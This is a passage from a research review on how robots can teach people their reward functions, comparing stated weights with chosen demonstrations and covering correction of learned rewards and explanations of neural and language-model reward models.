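Suppose the goal is two steps away, and the skateboard is three steps away in another direction. From the skateboard, the goal is five steps away. Each step of riding loses only 0.175, so fetching the skateboard gives −3 − 5 × 0.175, or about −3.9. Walking gives −2, so the robot should leave the skateboard alone. Now suppose the goal is six steps away and the skateboard is in the same place. The ride is nine steps long, and the total is about −4.6, compared with −6 for walking. The robot should fetch the skateboard this time, although neither the weights nor the distance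 to it have changed. (An extra step to pick it up wouldn't change either answer.)

Lee calls this "global" planning because the person has to think about the whole journey before choosing the first move. In the delivery task, a person can often decide about a patch of mud by looking at the area around it. Lee suggests that stated weights become less sufficient as a task gets more complex, but the two tasks differed in several ways at once. The skateboard grid had 24 squares and the delivery grid had 10, and the skateboard weights were awkward decimals, which made close comparisons harder to calculate.

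Raw regret also exaggerates the difference between the tasks. With each set of weights scaled to length one, as in Lee's analysis, the penalty for one step is about 0.21 in the delivery task and 0.72 in the skateboard task. Measured in steps, people who had only the weights had an average regret of 1.2 in the delivery task and 1.5 in the skateboard task. People who had only the lesson averaged 0.75 and 0.45. The lesson's advantage over the weights was therefore eight times as large in the skateboard task as in the delivery task in raw regret, but only a little more than twice as large in steps. This still supports Lee's view, but less strongly.

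### Was it the demonstrations or the practice?

As in the 2024 study, practice could explain some of the lesson's advantage. The lesson included both demonstrations and practice, while the group given only the weights read one page for each task and drew its first route in the final test.

The demonstrations-only group in Lee and colleagues' earlier study helps to separate the two, because it had no practice either. Its average regret was 0.21 in the delivery task and 0.62 in the skateboard task, compared with 0.25 and 1.07 for people who had only the weights. The delivery gap is about a fifth of a step, so showing and stating worked about equally well there without practice. In the skateboard task, demonstrations still worked clearly better. But the comparison is across two studies, and the people who watched demonstrations also spent longer on the lesson.

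Another reason for caution about comparing the lesson with the weights is that Lee appears to have reused the closed-loop lesson group from the earlier study. His tables list five groups across the two studies instead of six, with one set of results for the lesson, and its average regret is the same in both accounts. Lee reports that he assigned people to the three groups at random, but if he reused the lesson group, he can't have assigned people at random between that group and the two new ones.

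The comparison between weights alone and weights with the lesson doesn't have this problem, because both groups could see the same weights throughout. The lesson cut average regret by two thirds, from 0.66 to 0.22. This is the strongest evidence in the thesis that knowing the weights isn't enough to predict behaviour well.

It still doesn't show that people needed the demonstrations. To find out, researchers could give everyone the weights and have one group practise drawing routes, with feedback but no other demonstrations. If that group did as well as people who had the whole lesson, designers could leave out the demonstrations and the work of selecting them.

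### People who read the weights felt they understood

After the lesson but before the final test, participants rated how well they understood the robot's strategy, from 1 to 5. Those who had only the weights averaged 4.21, compared with 3.65 for those who had only the lesson (p < .001). The weights-only group also rated their method as easier to use.

People's ratings of their own understanding didn't reflect how well they would do. Those who had only the weights made larger mistakes in the skateboard task than in the delivery task, but rated their understanding slightly higher (4.28 compared with 4.15). For those who had only the lesson, the average rating fell from 4.02 in the delivery task to 3.29 in the skateboard task.

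The timing of the question probably explains some of this. People who had only the weights hadn't yet tried to predict a route, so nothing had exposed the gaps in their understanding. People in the lesson had just taken tests, and many had learned that they were wrong. One told Lee, "Each time I thought I understood the best strategy I was proved wrong."

This matters if people decide for themselves when to stop learning. Someone like Dana might read three numbers, feel ready and skip the examples. A designer who states the weights should therefore ask people to predict at least a few routes before letting them finish. Lee similarly recommends testing people and teaching them more where necessary.

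### When the person needs the weights themselves

Demonstrations do much worse if the aim is for people to know the weights. After the tests in the earlier study, Lee asked participants to guess the weights and checked only the signs, meaning whether each feature gained or lost points. In the delivery task, 40 of the 68 people who had the full closed-loop lesson got the signs right, compared with 34 of the 66 who had seen only demonstrations, a difference small enough to be chance.

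About four in ten people still had the sign of a weight wrong after the most thorough lesson available. They might have thought, for example, that the robot loses points by recharging. But the same group drew fairly good routes, with an average regret of less than one step. Some may have copied the demonstrations without working out why the robot acted as it did. Others may have had a sense of the trade-offs but found it hard to express them as numbers.

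An engineer who will adjust the robot's penalty for mud can't rely on a method with this error rate. Telling the engineer that the penalty is −3 is faster and more accurate. Demonstrations could then show what changing the penalty would do. If it went from −3 to −5, for instance, the robot would start going round the band of mud.

### Working with the robot instead of watching it

A person who shares a task with a robot has to plan for both of them. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Teaching of Collaborative Policies for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated table covered in toy ducks and Lego bricks. Each turn, the person and the robot simultaneously choose an item to clear. An item's value can depend on which partner picks it up. If both reach for the same item, neither gets it and the team loses points for the turn. The person's best choice therefore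 depends on what the robot is about to do.

Twelve people took part, three in each of four groups. Three of the groups watched easy, medium or hard demonstrations of the whole task. The fourth group got a score sheet listing each item's value to each partner, and could look at it while playing. Everyone played with four different sets of rewards.

The group that saw easy demonstrations got the best team scores. People with the score sheet were the worst at picking the team's strategy from a list. This suggests that stating the rewards doesn't make it obvious how to divide the work. The score sheet gives the value of each duck, but the person still has to work out that the robot will take the ducks and leave the bricks.

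However, each group had only three people, so one unusually good player could have produced this result, and Morris and colleagues report no tests of statistical significance. The number of examples could also have affected the result, because easy demonstrations showed simpler scenes and the algorithm generally needed more of them to teach the same reward. The study is best read as a pilot, as Morris and colleagues describe it.

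### What makes a reward complex?

Sanneman and Shah found that stated weights worked well even when the reward was complex, but in Lee's experiments they worked worst in the more complex task. These results may not conflict, because the studies mean different things by complexity. Sanneman and Shah count the features in the reward function. Lee's two tasks had the same number of features and differed in how much planning they required. The best method may depend on which kind of complexity the person faces.

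A reward function with ten features has nine ratios to teach. The four-example lesson used two demonstrations for each of the delivery robot's two ratios, so a similar lesson for ten features would need about 18, while the ten weights would fit on a card. Sanneman and Shah's experiment supports stating the weights when there are many features, or using abstractions when the full list is too much to take in. No study has compared stated weights with demonstrations chosen to teach a reward with many features; Lee's studies used at most three.

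Even so, people may not be able to use a long list. Lee describes an experiment in which participants had to predict a statistical model's estimate of an apartment's price. People who saw all the details of a model with eight features predicted its output worse than any other group, including people who saw a model with two features. The amount of information may have overloaded them.

Lee's skateboard results and the pilot with the shared table both suggest that adding demonstrations and practice helps when a person has to think several moves ahead. Neither study shows how much of the benefit comes from the demonstrations.

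**Unfamiliar movements.** The number of possible states is a poor measure of how hard a robot's reward function is to learn. Qian and Unhelkar's participants found the navigation robot the hardest of three to learn about, although it had only 400 possible states and the others had 3,200 and 80,000. Lee reports that some of the robot's movements were unintuitive. Someone who doesn't know where an action leads can't plan from stated weights or tell which alternatives the robot rejected in a demonstration. It makes sense to let people try the robot's movements before teaching the reward by either method, but no study has tested whether this changes which method works better.

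The experiments provide almost no evidence about features without obvious names, because researchers usually tell participants the features in advance, as Lee and colleagues did in 2022. A stated weight is useless if the person can't tell which feature it refers to. A demonstration might draw attention to an unnamed feature, though viewers could misread it.

Sanneman also varied the number of robots and how many other tasks people had to do while they received an explanation. Across her experiments, there was a trade-off between giving people complete information about the reward and keeping their workload down. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but only if they suited the task and the person. For example, "difficult ground" would suit a co-worker who wants to stay out of the robot's way, but not the person who has to clear the gravel.

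People rated scenarios more positively when they had more robots, which suggests another way to lower the workload. Several robots with simple, separate plans may be easier to understand than a few robots with complicated ones. This would change how the team works rather than how it explains itself.

Demonstrations take effort too. In the skateboard task, people rated demonstrations 2.82 out of 5 for usability, compared with 3.69 for stated weights. A person is unlikely to learn much from demonstrations in the middle of another task. The designer could teach with demonstrations before the person starts work and give a short reminder of the weights during the job, which is plausible but untested.

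### Doing both

For a robot with a few clear features, stating the weights takes so little time that there is rarely a reason to leave them out. In Lee's study, people who got both the weights and the lesson predicted routes about as well as people who got only the lesson, but felt they understood the robot better (4.19 compared with 3.65). They also gave higher ratings for attention and for how much each demonstration or test had helped.

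Some of the information may have been redundant. One participant said that a demonstration had reinforced the importance of an object whose value they already knew. Another already knew to avoid the yellow squares and would have taken the same route as the robot.

This redundancy isn't surprising, because the lesson was meant to teach weights that these participants could already see on the screen. Once people know the weights, the robot should choose its demonstrations differently. A map where the robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud would teach Dana nothing, since she can work that out from the weights. The map with four sensible routes would be more useful, because she might not have considered going round the mud and then to the station. The designer could find such maps by giving people the weights and noting which maps they still get wrong. Nobody has yet tested lessons built in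 this way.

The form of the numbers also matters. Weights scaled to length one are hard to add up mentally. People can count steps on the map, so a designer could give the same proportions by saying that crossing mud is as bad as three steps and recharging makes up for three and a half. Riding the skateboard for one step could be described as less than a fifth as bad as walking one. Lee's participants instead had to work with an "energy change" of 0.825%. Simpler numbers might have narrowed the gap between the weights and the lesson, but people would still have had to plan.

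Words can also help people interpret the examples. Lee cites earlier research in which explaining an agent's trade-offs in everyday language improved people's understanding and their confidence in it. The robot could show Carl the band of mud and add that it went through because the detour would have taken four extra steps, and it will take at most three to avoid mud. Carl would then not have to work out which feature of the map explained the route.

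A robot that tests people during the lesson can also decide which kind of help to give after a mistake. If Carl goes round the band because he thinks that mud is as bad as six steps, the robot can correct that one number without repeating the other weights. If Dana makes a mistake on the map with four routes, she needs to see the route she missed, because telling her the weights again won't help. The robot can't always tell from the route alone which kind of mistake a person has made, so it could first ask them how bad they think mud is.

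The following table summarises the choice for different situations.

| Situation | What to use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A few named features and short plans, as in the delivery task | State the weights, then practise with examples | The combination beat weights alone (p = .005). Without practice, showing and stating gave similar results. |
| A few named features and long plans, as in the skateboard task | Demonstrations, practice and feedback, with the weights visible | Adding the lesson to the weights cut regret from 1.07 to 0.32. The separate effect of practice is unknown. |
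| Many named features | State the weights, or use abstractions if there are too many | Direct information worked across different numbers of features. Demonstrations chosen for teaching are untested. |
| Features that are hard to name | Show examples and ask people what they noticed | Untested |
| Unfamiliar movements | Let people try the movements before teaching the reward | Untested as a way to choose between the methods |
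| A person who is busy with other tasks | A short abstraction suited to the job | Complete information raised workload. Abstractions were promising but had to fit the task. |
| A person who shares the task with the robot | Simple demonstrations of the whole team at work | A pilot with 12 people |
| A person who will adjust the weights | State the exact weights, then show what a change would do | After the full lesson in the delivery task, 28 of 68 people still had a sign wrong. |

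## Handle rewards that are learned, shared or hard to name

So far, the robot's reward function has been correct by definition, and the person only had to learn it. But many robots learn their reward functions from people and can learn them wrongly. The person then needs to see the errors to correct them.

Suppose Fay taught the delivery robot by steering it around a few maps. She thinks crossing mud is as bad as taking three steps, but the robot has learned that it is as bad as five. The tests described earlier compare a person's predictions with the robot's behaviour, so Fay would get a perfect score for learning that the robot's figure is five, even though the robot would still take detours she considers needless.

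### A wrong reward or a misleading demonstration

The robot shows Fay a band of mud and takes four extra steps to go round it. The detour accurately reflects the robot's reward, but that reward is wrong. Fay would have crossed the mud, so she can see that the penalty for mud is too high and lower it.

Now suppose the robot has learned the right penalty but exaggerates, taking four extra steps around a single patch instead of two. The demonstration is misleading even though the reward is correct, so if Fay lowers the penalty this time, she will make the reward wrong.

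A faithful demonstration can also hide an error. The two-step detour is the best route whether mud is as bad as three steps or five, so Fay would approve of it and discover the problem only when the robot reached a band of mud.

The designer can tell these cases apart by asking Fay what the robot will do on a new map and what it should do. On the map with the band, she thinks it should cross.

| Fay expects the robot to | The robot would | What needs correcting |
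|---|---|---|
| Go round | Go round | The reward |
| Go round | Cross | The lesson |
| Cross | Go round | Both, because the lesson hid a wrong reward |

*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to close the gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. Some robots communicate explicitly, for example by highlighting on a screen the places they have learned to reach, and others implicitly, through their behaviour while learning.

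### Questions that reveal what the robot has learned

A robot can learn a reward by showing a person two trajectories and asking which is better. It usually picks the pair that should reduce its uncertainty the most. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, point out that such questions can mislead the person about what the robot has learned. In their example, a robot arm has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. It shows one trajectory that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and doesn't stack them. The robot will learn about height from the answer, but the person will think the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go.

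Their robot therefore also considers what each question reveals. It summarises its own learning as a list, z\*, which contains the average and standard deviation of each feature across the trajectories it currently considers best. A small standard deviation means the robot is sure about that feature. The robot assumes that people read its questions the same way. If both trajectories stack the dishes, people conclude that it knows about stacking, and if the heights differ, that it is unsure about height.

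In the model, a question is less likely the further its averages and spreads are from those in z\*, measured by squared difference. In an example from Habibian and colleagues, stacking distance has an average and spread of 0, while height has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. The table compares three possible questions.

| Question | Stacking distances | Average heights | Mismatch with z\* |
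|---|---|---|---|
| One stacks and stays low, the other misses and stays high | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.54 |
| Both stack, at different heights | 0 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 |
| Both stack, with the same average height | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.09 |

The robot chooses the question Q that maximises

I(θ\*; q | Q) + λ × b(z\*)

The first term is the information the robot expects the answer q to give it about the person's true weights, θ\*. In the second term, b(z\*) is the probability the person assigns to the robot's actual state of learning after seeing the question. The designer sets λ. When λ is 0, the robot only gathers information, and at very high values it only reveals what it has learned.

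In the table, the middle question serves both aims well because it matches z\* and still asks about height. The aims conflict more as the robot becomes certain. The spreads in z\* shrink, so the most revealing question shows two nearly identical trajectories, and the robot learns little from the answer. Habibian and colleagues prove that their robot moves towards such questions over time, provided the person's preferences are fixed and their answers are consistent.

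They first checked whether people read questions this way. Fifty people watched a simulated arm ask questions chosen only to reveal what it had learned about three preferences, and correctly judged which preferences it was unsure about (p < .001). In another survey of 50 people, it made no significant difference whether each question conveyed one preference or all of them (p = .66).

Ten people then taught a real robot arm three tasks. After eight questions per task, they rated the combined questions as easier to answer, more revealing and better focused than purely informative ones (p < .01 for each). Their ratings of the behaviour the robot learned did not differ significantly between the two kinds of question (p = .233), but ten people are too few to show that it learned equally well from both. The reported degrees of freedom, 1 and 78, suggest that the analysis treated several ratings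 from the same person as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

A further study with ten new people provides the most relevant evidence for correcting a robot. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People were undecided about whether it had learned any of the three preferences after twelve informative questions, but after the combined questions they recognised that it had learned the other two and not the cup preference (p < .001).

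In the other task, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions. People who got the combined questions typically stopped after about six, while those who got informative questions never stopped before the limit of twelve.

These studies mostly tested whether people notice that a robot is unsure. Fay's robot may instead be quite sure, wrongly, that mud is as bad as five steps. A revealing question would then show two routes that both go round the band, which exposes the error but gives Fay no good answer. Participants in the studies could choose either trajectory or "I don't know", but a robot that might be confidently wrong should also offer "neither" and let the person draw the route they want.

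### Telling the person which feature is uncertain

The robot could instead name the feature it is unsure about and ask for another demonstration. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested this with a robot learning to carry a cup of coffee across a table. A person who concentrates on keeping the cup upright may pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was busy with the cup.

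Merker and colleagues represent this with an attention value β for each feature. The probability of a demonstration depends on the sum of β × θ × φ over the features, where θ is the feature's weight and φ is the amount of the feature. Only the product of β and θ affects what the person does, so a heavy penalty with little attention can look the same as a light penalty with full attention.

To find the neglected features, the robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. People keep a feature fairly constant when they attend to it, so a large variance suggests neglect. What counts as large depends on the feature, so the researchers simulated demonstrators who did or did not optimise each one and recorded the variances. The robot then calculates which set of neglected features best explains the variances it observes. A language model removes features irrelevant to the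 task beforehand, such as the distance to a fork, because these vary too.

This test can fail when a feature is missing from the demonstrations. If none of Fay's maps had mud, every demonstration would have zero mud crossings, whether or not she cared about mud. The variance would also be zero, so the test would not reveal that the robot had learned nothing about mud.

Once the robot has found a neglected feature, such as the distance to the laptop, it says that it is uncertain how to handle that feature and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. It then learns from all the demonstrations together, relying mostly on the new ones for that feature's weight and mostly on the original ones for the other features' weights.

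In the user study, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand in three conditions. The robot either asked for more demonstrations without comment, first showed the trajectory it currently rated best, or named the uncertain feature. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks in every condition. The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test trajectories.

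| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature worked significantly better than showing the behaviour or doing nothing (p < .001). Showing the behaviour was no better than doing nothing (p = .966), and people who watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had neglected.

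However, most of the benefit seems to come from how the robot used the demonstrations. The table's figures include the special weighting only for the condition in which the robot named the feature. Without the weighting, demonstrations from that condition changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ .183). They reasonably argue that the weighting is justified only when the robot has directed the person's attention, but the study doesn't establish that the sentence led people to give better demonstrations.

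The sentence was also ambiguous. Some people who heard that the robot was uncertain about the laptop kept the cup as far away as possible, while others demonstrated a comfortable working distance and so moved the cup closer than before. In this study the robot always named the right feature, but a real robot would sometimes ask about the wrong one.

The comparison is weak evidence about well-chosen demonstrations because the robot showed only its current best trajectory, which, like the two-step detour, may not expose the error clearly. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two chose neither. One who liked watching said it was easier to make a small change to an existing path. For Fay, the robot could do both by saying that it is unsure about mud, then showing the route it would take past the band and asking her to correct it.

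### When the features are unknown or the reward is a neural network

Both approaches, like most of this research, assume that the person can recognise the reward's features. This assumption can fail if the reward is a weighted sum of features that the person doesn't know about, or if it is a neural network, which calculates a score from millions of internal numbers with no obvious meaning. The table shows how each case affects the steps of the teaching method.

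| Step | The person doesn't know the features | The reward is a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a route into limits on the weights | The robot can do this, but the person can't | There are no meaningful weights to limit |
| Estimate what the person still doesn't know | The estimate is wrong | There is no small space of weights to measure |
| Cover all the limits with a few demonstrations | Some limits mean nothing to the person | There is no short list of limits to cover |
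| Teach one trade-off at a time | Works after the person has learned the features | There are no named features to separate |
| Correct a wrong prediction | A missed feature can look like a wrong weight | The robot can show a better route but can't name the trade-off |
| Test predictions on new maps | Works | Works if the robot can find good routes |

If the features have names, the robot should teach the person those features first. Until it does, another demonstration of the same trade-off may only make the person more confident in a wrong explanation.

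When the reward function is a neural network, a robot can still teach people about it by comparing behaviours. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) show a person part of the agent's trajectory, an alternative from the same starting point, and the average reward for each. If a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, the person can guess that the reward function penalises swerving.

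Giving the scores makes each comparison much more informative. If the delivery robot's viewer sees that the five-step detour scores −5 in total and the direct route, with three steps and one patch of mud, scores −6, they can calculate that a step is −1 and mud is −3, and use those values on every map. A neural network might score the next patch of mud differently for reasons no one can see, so a few examples can suggest a pattern but can't confirm it.

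Wehner and colleagues use six criteria to choose the alternatives. The two trajectories should get clearly different rewards, resemble each other and be short. They should start at a moment when the choice matters, the alternative should be plausible, and each example should add something new. Two algorithms search for pairs with a high weighted score on these criteria.

The researchers tested the method on a reward learned for a simulated rescue in a burning building. In place of a person, another neural network learned from the examples and predicted the rewards of new trajectories. The examples made its predictions more accurate, though not perfect. This shows that the examples contain usable information, but a network can compare far more examples than a person can and may detect patterns that a person would miss.

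**Reward models for language models.** Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, a neural network that scores responses by how likely people are to prefer them. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains why a reward model prefers one response to another by changing the responses slightly. For each of 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness and verbosity, a language model makes the preferred response worse and the rejected one better, and the reward model scores the results.

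A changed response is a *counterfactual* if the change reverses the preference and a *semifactual* if it doesn't. In one example, where a student asks for advice about exams, making the preferred answer vaguer lowers its score but leaves it ahead, while making it encourage cheating puts it behind. Similarly, in the delivery robot's first two examples, adding one patch of mud changes which route the robot takes.

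Jiang and colleagues repeat this over many pairs to find how often each attribute reverses a model's preference. They then look for typical examples, where the attributes have nearly the same order of influence as they do overall. This resembles choosing demonstrations for a lesson, but the examples are meant to show the reward model's usual behaviour rather than rule out wrong beliefs about it.

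In one of these examples, a reward model rightly preferred a response that declined to help with betting on dog fights, but it mistakenly scored that response higher when the researchers made it disrespectful or added false information. In another, two reward models both preferred a response that protected someone's privacy. Changing the tone was enough to reverse one model's preference, while the other's reversed only when the response's sensitivity or informativeness changed. Someone who saw only the original choice would have thought the models agreed for the same reason.

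The method found counterfactuals for both responses in 69% and 80% of comparisons on two datasets of short responses, but in only 33% on a dataset of long ones. The baseline methods found them in at most 26%. These figures measure the quality of the examples, not whether people who see them can predict the reward model better. The researchers also named the attributes. A change meant to make a response less helpful may also make it shorter, so a person could mistake an effect of length for one of helpfulness.

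Other recent work searches the training data for the source of an error. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) starts with an unsatisfactory response that a reward model scored highly and finds training examples with similar internal features. These examples could show a developer which data to fix, though people may not see the similarity that the network found.

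*GRACE* (2025) replaces the network with readable code. A language model takes expert trajectories with the goal states marked and writes a Python reward function that gives those trajectories high scores. The features have names again, so people who read code can check them and correct mistakes directly. For everyone else, the robot can again use the demonstrations from the earlier lessons, because it can say which features each one is about.

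### Teaching a reward that two partners share

A reward can also be hard to teach because it depends on what two partners do. Suppose a co-worker and the delivery robot must each fetch one of two packages. The routes are equally long, but one crosses a patch of mud. The penalty for mud is 3 if the robot crosses it and 1 if the co-worker does, because the co-worker wears boots. The team does best if the co-worker takes the muddy route.

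A demonstration of this shows only that mud is no worse for the co-worker than for the robot, not how bad it is for either. If all three features can have different weights for each partner, the lesson has to teach five ratios instead of two.

In the duck-and-brick task described earlier, Morris and colleagues adapted the set-cover algorithm to such a reward. The features depend on both partners' actions, and each demonstration shows the robot working with an ideal human partner. Showing both partners matters because some good choices make sense only alongside the other partner's. For example, a person should sometimes pick up nothing so that the robot can take an item worth more when the robot collects it.

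The pilot was too small to show whether this method works better than stating the rewards. The participants' reported ages also contain an error, since the average of 22.67 is above the stated range of 18 to 21.

Even in a larger study, a high team score wouldn't show that people had learned the shared reward, because they could have copied the ideal partner in the demonstrations. For instance, if that partner fetched the package on the left because the mud was on that side, the co-worker might learn to always fetch the left package. Moving the mud to the other route would distinguish copying from learning the reward, because someone who understood the reward would switch packages.

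The demonstrations also leave out what happens when the person makes a mistake. They don't show, for example, whether a co-worker who heads for the wrong package should turn back or count on the robot to adapt. A lesson for partners should include a few such cases, since people will make mistakes while they are still learning.

Morris and colleagues assume that the robot knows the right shared reward. A robot that had to learn it might underestimate how much the co-worker dislikes mud, with or without boots. In that case, the designer should ask the co-worker both how the co-worker and robot ought to divide the work and how the co-worker expects the robot to divide it.
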